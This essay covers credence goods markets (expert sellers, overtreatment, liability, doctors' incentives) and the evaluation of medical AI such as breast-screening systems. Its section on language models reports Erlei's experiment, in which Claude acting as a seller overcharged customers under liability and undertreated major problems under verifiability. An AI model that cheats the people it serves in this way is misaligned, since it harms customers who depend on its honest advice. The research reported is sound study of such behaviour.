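Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 undergraduates, in groups of four sellers and four customers who played 16 rounds. Half the problems were major, and solving one was worth 10 to the customer. Sellers set their own prices, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 for the round. The researchers tried every combination of liability, verifiability, letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and letting them choose among sellers. The table shows efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

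| Market | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous seller | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| One recognisable seller | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Choice of anonymous sellers | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Choice of recognisable sellers | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability made a large difference in every kind of market. In the simplest one, verifiability alone had no effect, because sellers could still do too little and did so for 60 per cent of the major problems they treated. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier suggested that a mechanic could prove her honesty by leaving the replaced parts in the boot of the car, but after the experiment they and Sutter concluded that this can't be an effective remedy.

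Sellers rarely set the equal mark-ups that would have made verifiability work. In the simplest market with verifiability alone, only about 4 per cent of price pairs had them. The most common prices were 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. These prices divide the gains equally if the seller is honest, but she earns a profit of 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one.

Even the few sellers who chose equal mark-ups overtreated 40 per cent of the minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller keeps 2 whichever treatment she provides. A customer with a minor problem ends up with 6 if she treats him properly and 2 if she overtreats him. A seller who dislikes earning less than her customer can therefore reduce his earnings to match hers without losing any money, and Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers did this. The rate comes from few cases, but it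 shows a weakness in the theory. Equal mark-ups only make an expert indifferent between treatments, so she needs some other reason to choose the right one. Professional pride might give surgeons that reason, but a liking for surgery could lead them to operate unnecessarily.

Letting customers recognise sellers raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent of opportunities when neither rule applied. Customers were relying more on sellers who still undertreated about as often as before. They could remember only their own experience, and a customer with a minor problem could not find out whether a seller gave everyone the minor treatment. Public ratings might work better. Letting customers choose among sellers lowered prices by about 2 and brought in more customers, but without liability it raised efficiency only where verifiability applied.

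The success of liability in the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the computer made it impossible for sellers to undertreat, which no court can do. The experiment does show that the kinds of cheating still possible under liability may do limited harm. Sellers under liability billed three-quarters of their minor treatments as major ones, but this only moved money from customers to sellers. Customers still earned 2.1 a round. When neither rule applied, they earned 1.0, less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out of the market.

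In the simplest market, 27 per cent of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though nothing stopped them from cheating.

### Language models as sellers and customers

People increasingly get this kind of advice from AI systems, and Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, replaced the students with a language model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each simulated market, four copies acted as sellers and four as customers for a single round, with the same costs and values as before. Erlei told the sellers to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the total payoff of both, and gave a fourth group no objective. He ran 40 markets for each objective under each of three conditions: no rule, verifiability and liability.

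Every customer approached a seller when there was liability, and none did when there wasn't. The customers couldn't see what objective the sellers had, and they expected to be cheated. They were right about sellers told to maximise their own payoff and sellers with no objective, since both tended to cheat when the rules allowed it, but they were often wrong about sellers with other objectives.

How well an objective worked depended on the rule. Under liability, sellers told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92 per cent of the time, because overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total. Sellers told to be fair charged the honest price 98 per cent of the time. Under verifiability, sellers told to be fair undertreated about half of the major problems, while those told to maximise the total were honest. Anyone who writes an objective for such a system has to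 test it against each kind of cheating that the rules do not prevent.

Erlei also recruited people to play. When people took both roles, 66 per cent of customers approached a seller even with no rule in force, and about 30 per cent of sellers intended to cheat at least one customer. When the seller was a model working to maximise its owner's payoff, only 44 to 50 per cent of customers approached it, and efficiency fell from 61 to about 38 per cent. With a liability rule in force, markets with AI sellers were as efficient as markets with human ones.

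In one version, Erlei gave the model records of 300 choices from the human market, and under verifiability it then posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it equal mark-ups. Customers came to it as often as they came to human sellers, presumably because it had no financial reason to cheat. But it undertreated every customer with a major problem, although it gained nothing by doing so. The students with equal mark-ups also had no financial reason to cheat, but they had tended to overtreat.

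In the last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model, and most did. In half of their games, they could also choose its objective. With no rule in force, 80 per cent of customers approached a seller when they could see that choice, compared with 66 per cent when it was hidden, and efficiency was 74 per cent compared with 52. The share of customers who went to a model maximising its owner's payoff fell from 53 per cent when the choice was hidden to 11 per cent when it was visible, and most of them switched to a model maximising the total payoff.

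That disclosure was bound to be true because Erlei controlled both the instructions and what the customers saw. But a company could announce one objective and use another. Erlei accepts this and expects customers to mostly discount unregulated claims.

Simulated markets are an easy way to find out how a particular model responds when one rule or instruction changes, but they are much weaker evidence of how AI advisers behave in general. Forty runs of one model are closer to one person playing 40 times than to 40 people playing once. The wording may also have encouraged cheating. Where there was no liability, even the sellers with no objective were reminded that there would be no future visits and that they had no legal duty to solve the problem. The sellers also always knew the right diagnosis, unlike any medical adviser. These games don't test the harder question of whether rewards and penalties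 can bind a far more capable system.

### Doctors as patients

Overtreatment was uncommon in the student experiment but seems to be a serious problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons. Someone else usually sets doctors' fees, and may make the bigger treatment more profitable. Diagnosis is unreliable, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to do more. And insured patients don't pay for the extra treatment.

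The last of these can affect kind doctors as well as greedy ones. In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) model an expert who cares somewhat about the customer. If the customer is fully insured, caring more about him makes the expert more likely to overtreat, because the extra treatment may help him and someone else pays. In their experiment, insurance made sellers less likely to choose the efficient treatment, but it also brought in so many more customers that the market did better overall.

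None of this shows that real doctors take advantage of what patients don't know. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, looked for evidence of this in childbirth. American obstetricians usually earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and a caesarean takes less time on average. A patient in labour can't easily get a second opinion. If obstetricians exploit patients' lack of knowledge, they should do so less when the patient is a doctor.

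Johnson and Rehavi set out the reasoning in a small model. The obstetrician gains an extra profit π from a caesarean, but an informed patient will refuse one she doesn't need and think less of the doctor who suggested it. The obstetrician guesses that the patient is informed with probability p. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery to patients who fall short of the proper medical threshold by up to

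(1 − p)π / 2p.

This margin is 4.5 times π if p is 0.1, half of π if p is 0.5, and about a twentieth of π if p is 0.9. An uninformed patient also gains if the obstetrician can't tell her from an informed one, so the knee patient might do well to bring a friend who is a nurse.

The researchers linked California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors. They studied first births to mothers aged 24 to 45 in families where at least one parent had a degree. Of these mothers, 3,286 were doctors and about 579,000 were not. About 15 per cent of the births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides the care itself. Nearly all of this HMO's doctors earned salaries, and the hospital gained nothing from an extra caesarean. The table gives the unadjusted share of births by caesarean.

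| Hospital | Mothers who were doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Not owned by the HMO | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Owned by the HMO | 31.0% | 26.1% |

After adjustment for age, health and other differences, doctors who gave birth outside the HMO hospitals had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points lower than other mothers, a reduction of about 7 per cent. Johnson and Rehavi give a figure of about 10 per cent in their summary. The whole difference came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour began, which were 11 per cent less common among mothers who were doctors. The two groups had planned caesareans about equally often, so doctors don't seem simply to dislike the operation. The doctors and their babies also had fewer health problems.

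Mothers who were not doctors had fewer caesareans in the HMO hospitals than elsewhere, but the adjusted rate for doctors was the same in both. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because if obstetricians were just taking more care over colleagues, or if doctors were more willing to endure a long labour, the gap between doctors and other mothers should have appeared in the HMO hospitals too. But only 520 of the doctors gave birth there, so chance alone could easily have moved their rate by four percentage points.

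Later studies of doctors as patients found much less. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compared doctors with other patients in the US military's health system. The doctors were only slightly better at getting recommended care and avoiding low-value care, and not on every measure. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2022) examined how well people in Sweden followed 63 guidelines on medicines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them about 54 per cent of the time, and doctors and their close relatives about 4 percentage points less often.

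These findings don't refute Johnson and Rehavi, because the doctors' incentives differ. An obstetrician paid per procedure gains by recommending the procedure, and an informed patient can object. A Swedish doctor writing a routine prescription usually gains little either way, so there is less exploitation for a patient's knowledge to prevent. Doctors may also have good reasons, not shown in the records, for ignoring a guideline.

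But the later studies count against the idea that poor care persists mainly because patients don't know better. If having a medical degree changes a patient's care so little, reading a leaflet will presumably change it less. Even in childbirth, having the degree prevented only about one in nine unplanned caesareans. Among mothers without one, the rate was 3 percentage points lower in HMO hospitals than in the others, a bigger difference than the degree made, although the two groups of hospitals may have had different patients. For most patients, changing how hospitals earn their money looks more promising than teaching them about obstetrics.

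### Lawsuits and lost licences

The computer in the student experiment enforced the rule automatically, but a patient who sues has to prove that the doctor broke it. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court can't easily establish whether someone is still in pain, and that the result of a treatment may depend on what the patient did afterwards. For example, a knee may be stiff because the surgeon operated badly or because the patient skipped her exercises.

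Malpractice liability can also cause overtreatment. In the experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, 40 per cent of customers had a major problem, and a seller who gave one of them the minor treatment paid a penalty of 50. In one version, the diagnosis was right only 70 per cent of the time, so a customer diagnosed with a minor problem still had a 22 per cent chance of having a major one. Giving him the minor treatment therefore carried an expected penalty of 11, while the major treatment carried none. If both treatments had the same mark-up, a selfish seller would give everyone the major treatment, although following the diagnosis would be slightly better for seller and customer combined.

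In this case, the seller does best by following the diagnosis each time if the minor treatment earns her between 11 and 30 more than the major one, so the mark-ups should not be equal. The upper limit is about 30 because that would be the expected penalty for giving the minor treatment after a diagnosis of "major". Few health systems pay doctors more for doing less, and setting the right difference would require knowing how reliable doctors' diagnoses are.

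It is unclear how much defensive surgery happens. Johnson and Rehavi review several studies of caesareans. Two found that malpractice pressure led to slightly more caesareans, one found no effect, and one found a sizeable decrease. Lawsuits are probably most useful against harm that a patient can prove, such as an operation on the wrong knee. They offer her little protection against a doubtful recommendation to operate if the operation itself goes smoothly.

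A regulator can also take away the expert's licence. Losing a licence hurts a surgeon far more than most fines, so infrequent checks might be enough to deter her. But regulators may hesitate to use a penalty that ends a career. In 1976, a court convicted the doctor Harold Shipman of forging prescriptions to obtain an opioid for himself. The General Medical Council could have struck him off, but sent him a warning letter. He returned to practice, and nearly all of the patients he is known to have murdered died after that.

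### Changing how the expert earns money

Fee-for-service pays a doctor for each service she provides, which gives her a reason to work hard and see many patients. It also rewards her for choosing the services with the largest mark-up. Johnson and Rehavi cite a study of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in which the caesarean rate rose by 0.7 percentage points when the extra fee for a caesarean rose by 100 dollars.

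Under capitation, a doctor receives a fixed sum for each patient, whatever care the patient gets. If the minor treatment costs her 2 and the major one costs 6, a payment of 7 leaves her 5 when she gives the minor treatment and 1 when she gives the major one. That tempts her to undertreat and to avoid patients who look likely to need a lot of care.

A salary removes both temptations, as long as the hospital bears the costs and doesn't pass its own incentives on to its doctors. The HMO in California paid bonuses to medical groups that stayed under budget. In its hospitals, mothers who were doctors had more caesareans than other mothers, which might mean that the other mothers had too few, but the figures are unadjusted. A salary also gives a doctor no financial reason to make an effort. In rural India, doctors with both public and private jobs gave worse care in the public ones than in the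 private clinics, where patients paid them directly.

Each way of paying therefore needs a different kind of audit. If surgeons earn a fee per operation, reviewers should mostly look for operations that patients didn't need. Under capitation, they should look for patients who needed an operation and didn't get one. These patients are harder to find because they have no surgical record. Under a salary, reviewers should look for rushed or careless assessments.

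The hospital could instead separate diagnosis from treatment, so that whoever decides whether a patient needs surgery earns nothing from performing it. Dulleck and colleagues cite research by Iizuka on Japan, where many doctors sell the medicines they prescribe. Iizuka found that the mark-ups on different drugs influenced what these doctors prescribed, even after he accounted for patients' health.

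Separating diagnosis from treatment takes time, so it is little use to a woman in labour. It can also lose information. In another study that Dulleck and colleagues cite, combining the two made care for coronary artery disease more expensive, but under some conditions patients did better. Private payments can also undo the separation. The Chinese doctors who prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients did so only when they expected a kickback. A rule separating the jobs therefore has to cover payments between the people who do them.

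### Telling the client about the conflict

Disclosure is the mildest of these tools. The surgeon keeps her fee but must tell the patient about it, and the patient decides how much to discount her advice.

When an expert discloses a conflict of interest, patients may discount the advice too little, and the expert may feel freer to exaggerate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when it stayed secret. Estimators who were told of the conflict didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration, and they earned less than those who weren't told.

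Disclosure worked much better in Erlei's market, where customers could see all four sellers' objectives and switch to another seller. The people guessing at coins had one adviser each and could only guess how biased that adviser was. Telling the knee patient that her surgeon is paid per operation will probably help her most if she can also find a surgeon who isn't.

An insurer that pays for thousands of knee operations can protect patients by paying an assessing surgeon the same amount whatever she advises, forbidding payments to her from the surgeons who operate, and auditing some cases where she advised against surgery as well as some where she recommended it. A patient on her own can get some of this protection by telling the surgeon giving a second opinion, before he looks at the scan, that someone else will do any operation.

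## Matching reliance on medical AI to its accuracy

A hospital can test an AI system that reads scans more thoroughly than it can test a surgeon. It can run the system on 100,000 old scans from patients whose later health is known, then run the same scans again next month. But even an accurate system helps patients only if doctors follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A hospital therefore has to find out how accurate the system is on its own patients, then get users to match their reliance to that accuracy. Breast screening has some of the best evidence on accuracy, but studies of how people use AI advice are less encouraging.

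### A trial of AI in breast screening

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Sometimes both radiologists miss a cancer that is then found before the next screening. These cancers, called interval cancers, are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening.

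*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the image. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

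| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

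The researchers mainly tested whether the lighter reading would lead to more interval cancers, and decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI passed narrowly, since the upper end of that interval was just under the 20 per cent limit. The 12 per cent reduction comes from a difference of 11 cancers, which could easily be chance, although ecancer presents the reduction as proven.

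The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years. Some of these may have been dangerous cancers caught early, but others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. If the surplus of 65 cancers (76 minus 11) were all harmless, the AI group's sensitivity for the rest would be about 77 per cent, not 80.5.

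*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view that AI found dangerous cancers early, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. The next screening rounds should help, because if AI did find dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up later in the AI group.

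Researchers could not have answered this question with the old scans alone. Testing a system on them can show that it flags more cancers, but only a comparison group shows how many cancers there would have been without it. However, MASAI covers only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It also tested radiologists working with AI, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists.

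### Testing the system where it will be used

A hospital elsewhere can't assume that it will get the Swedish results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of how well AI does on its own, measured by AUC, the chance that the system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pooled figure was 0.89, but a new programme's result can be expected to fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range, the AI would be much worse at telling the two groups apart than the average suggests.

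*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports how a Google system performed on old scans and then in working NHS clinics. The first stage used mammograms from 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016 and followed for 39 months. The system caught 54 per cent of the cancers, and the first human reader caught 44 per cent. Its specificity was 94.3 per cent, slightly below the reader's 95.2. The 54 and 44 per cent figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later. For cancers found at screening, the system's sensitivity was 91 per cent, so a buyer has to ask which cancers a company's figure covers.

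The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites in 2023. It read the scans of 9,266 women soon after they were taken, but its answers had no effect on anyone's care. Within about two weeks, it was clear that the system was recommending far too many recalls. At one screening service, it would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women, against 3.8 per cent for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3 and 5.3 per cent.

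The system ranked women by risk as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods when the researchers counted cancers the same way. But they had set the recall threshold using data from about 2016, and by 2023 it no longer suited the scans. The change of equipment may partly explain this. Even in the older data, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on the older model. After the researchers reset the threshold, recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, which was still high at the second service.

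This is a good reason to run a silent trial before any AI system affects care. The trial did not harm patients, and it exposed a fault that could have sent hundreds of healthy women for unnecessary further checks. But a short trial includes few cancers. The London study had only 73 found at screening. If a system caught 90 per cent of 73 cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from the low eighties to the high nineties. A hospital can learn within weeks that a system recalls too many women, but finding out that it misses too many cancers may take years.

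The same scarcity makes it hard to check the system for particular groups of patients. Kelly and colleagues saw no systematic disparities, but for women of mixed ethnicity they could not rule out a shortfall larger than the 5 per cent they had chosen as acceptable. Their study was large, but it included only 1,132 of these women, of whom perhaps 20 had cancer.

### When a good record expires

A system that passes its tests can later become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that has correctly learned to link living near a toxic factory with a higher risk of serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still treats the postcode as a risk factor, and some patients have surgery they don't need.

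The CUSUM charts that can track deaths among a surgeon's patients can also track an AI system's recall rate. But Kelly and colleagues found that drift was hard to spot in a low-risk population because the number of women with suspicious scans varies from week to week. Comparing the system with human readers of the same scans helps, since a real change in the patients should affect both. The comparison is less useful for detecting missed cancers, because these come to light slowly and the readers may have missed them too.

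When a company replaces one version of the software with another, such as 1.2 with 1.3, the hospital needs to evaluate the new version separately because its accuracy may differ. The hospital can run the new version on a stored set of scans and look at every case where the two versions disagree, which would be impossible with surgeons. The company shouldn't have access to those scans, because it could tune the new version to do well on them. If the disagreements were common, the hospital would also need another silent trial, since the stored scans come from past patients and machines.

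### Whether accuracy is enough

A system may pass all these tests even though nobody can say how it reaches its answers. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that a system's accuracy compared with the alternatives should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Medicine has always relied partly on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

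*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor can reasonably believe an AI's diagnosis without an explanation of how the system reached it, provided the system is reliable. A hospital might buy a second program to explain the first by colouring in the parts of a scan that supposedly led it to flag cancer. But the doctor can't check the second program either, so she would have to trust that the colours show what really happened inside the first. The paper's signs of reliability are testing against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts.

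They caution that a justified belief does not by itself justify treatment. In their example, a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, so making it more accurate wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

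Véliz and colleagues reply that it is harder to separate fact from value when the system is opaque. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient may not be able to tell whether it has prioritised a longer life over less pain. They also doubt that the signs of reliability would reveal overtreatment, and think only randomised trials can. They add that many algorithms change, whereas aspirin's mechanism stays the same.

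The extra cancers found in MASAI support their point about overtreatment. I would separate two cases of hidden values, because opacity matters much less in one of them.

In screening, the main value judgement is the threshold, meaning how many healthy women to recall for each extra cancer found. A screening programme can see, debate and change this number, as the London researchers did, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the system. A chemotherapy recommendation contains many such judgements but doesn't show them. A hospital should ask for a system that lists several treatments with their likely effects, as Durán and Jongsma also suggest.

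Explanations may still be useful by changing what doctors do. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. Suppose doctors alone are right 80 per cent of the time. With an opaque system that is 90 per cent accurate, but which they follow in only half of cases, chosen at random, they are right 85 per cent of the time. With an interpretable system that is 88 per cent accurate, and which they follow in 90 per cent of cases, again at random, they are right about 87 per cent of the time. Trials are needed to find out whether real doctors behave like this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly claims that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate.

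### Relying on software without trusting it

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley accepts that people can rely on an accurate AI system but argues that they cannot trust it. He agrees with Baier and others that trust takes more than reliance. He argues that an AI system has no goodwill towards the patient, and that nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis.

He thinks this matters because doctors will have to defer to systems that outperform them but can't care about patients. What happens to a patient will then depend less on someone who can care about her. Patients who trust their doctors are also more willing to seek care and tell them embarrassing facts, so losing that trust could affect patients' health as well as their feelings.

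One reply is that the patient can trust the people who develop the system and control its quality. Starke and colleagues call this indirect trust, and *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, adopts their view. Another reply is to define trust differently. The experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed on a minimal definition, in which trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretion over a particular task.

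Hatherley could accept both replies, since he sets trust in institutions aside and has no objection to people relying on reliable machines. But the first reply is still useful, because a hospital can't appeal to a program's conscience. It has to rely on the company that sells the program and the staff who monitor it to have a conscience and to fear being sued.

It is less clear that patients will come to see AI as replacing doctors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but didn't trust the AI more for catching it, and they still treated the human adviser as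 responsible.

The study tested timetabling rather than medical decisions, and each of the six versions of the task had only about 26 people, too few to detect modest effects. If patients react in the same way, though, they will still blame doctors who have lost much of their control over decisions. In *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Klincewicz expects something similar. Patients accept a bad outcome as bad luck when they believe that the doctor cared about them and followed professional standards. If the doctor merely passed on a program's answer, they may feel betrayed by the doctor and blame medicine as a whole.

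### Why agreement is a poor measure

Hospitals often judge how well doctors use an AI system by how often they agree with it. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 scans and is right on 90 of them. Three doctors each follow its advice on 90 of the scans.

| Doctor | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
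| A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

All three doctors agree with the system equally often, but A catches every error and C catches none. B rejects advice at random and would do better to follow the system every time. A hospital that tried to raise agreement would harm A's patients. It should instead report the share of correct advice that doctors followed and the share of incorrect advice that they rejected.

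Agreement is even less informative in screening because nearly everyone is healthy. If radiologists recall 5 per cent of women, a broken system that never recalls anyone would agree with them 95 per cent of the time. Agreement also includes cases where the doctor would have given the same answer without help, whereas the decision-theoretic benchmark described earlier excludes them.

Breast screening shows why both kinds of rejection need counting. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with AI, the new pair flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Combining readers who make different mistakes could therefore find many more cancers, but some of that gain may be lost when the two readers disagree, because other radiologists then arbitrate and can overrule the AI.

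*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this step with 22 readers, who arbitrated 8,732 cases drawn from 50,000 women. They rejected many of the AI's false alarms, which improved specificity, but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that were found later. After arbitration, screening with AI was no worse than with two human readers, within a 5 per cent margin, and took less work. It may be unfair to call the rejection of correct warnings under-reliance, since a radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in a scan has little reason to accept the AI's warning. Still, some of the benefit found in the simulation would probably disappear in a real clinic.

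### What doctors do with wrong advice

Explanations may do less than researchers first hoped to help people tell good advice from bad. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of breathing failure. They were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. A deliberately biased system cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding image explanations that exposed the bias made no significant difference.

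*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that displaying the system's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think harder, such as having them decide before they saw the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that helped them most. Neither experiment involved doctors.

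Language models make the problem harder because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. The 44 doctors in the study had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

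Doctors given advice without planted errors averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given advice with them averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about twice that. The doctors' training evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors. But the trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better on their own. It also tested a system that was wrong half the time, which is far worse than any a hospital should buy.

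More recent reviews also don't support explanations as a general remedy. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that they may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the system presents them and how clinicians interpret them. A hospital would probably do better to tell its doctors where the system fails, such as on scans from a particular machine, and to occasionally insert known errors into their work to see who notices.

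### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients now consult language models without a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever source that person would normally use at home.

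On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the group without the models. Some people left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion among several but didn't pick it.

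The models in the study, including GPT-4o, are now old, and later ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. People may also describe their own chest pain more carefully than an invented one. But the gap between 95 and 35 per cent is so large that evaluators cannot judge a medical chatbot by its examination results and have to test it with the people who will use it.

### Losing the ability to manage without it

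Reliance on AI that is well judged today can still weaken the doctor's own skill, which is the fallback when the system fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

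In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. A fall of six percentage points is alarming in experienced doctors after so short a time. However, this was not a randomised trial, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have been different in the second period. Doctors using AI in that period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate, which hints that something else changed.

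The study is a reason to check for loss of skill, but not yet to assume it. A hospital could check by switching the AI off for a random tenth of sessions and tracking the detection rate in them. This would also give doctors practice, though patients in those sessions would get somewhat worse care if the AI really helps. Without such a check, a hospital could gradually come to rely on the AI too much. The threshold calculation favors deferring more when doctors' unaided judgment is worse, so doctors who lost their skill by relying on AI would seem to have good reason to rely on it more.

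### Systems that act without a doctor

Removing the doctor altogether can save money. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 women invited to British breast screening at age 50, and found that replacing both human readers with AI was very likely to be the most cost-effective choice. Keeping both readers and adding AI produced the greatest health benefit, but cost too much. The paper warns that these results depend on accuracy figures that may not hold up in routine use.

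No trial has yet tested AI-only screening the way MASAI tested AI with radiologists. British rules still require two human readers. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial of whether one specialist with AI can do the work of two for most scans. Nearly 700,000 women will take part, and a specialist will still see every scan.

If a programme dropped its human readers, it would lose its quickest way to notice errors. Having radiologists read a random 5 per cent of the scans that the AI had cleared would reveal few of its misses. Among 5,000 such scans, only about 15 might contain cancers that would surface before the next screening, and radiologists would miss many of those too. The programme would have to wait up to three years to learn how many cancers it was missing.

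Autonomous diagnosis already exists for a narrower task. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. In the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the system detected 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91 per cent of those without. Experts could grade every patient's eyes independently, so the researchers knew which answers were right.

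Prescribing is harder to score. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor deciding each case. The system can't start a patient on a new drug or renew controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked more independently.

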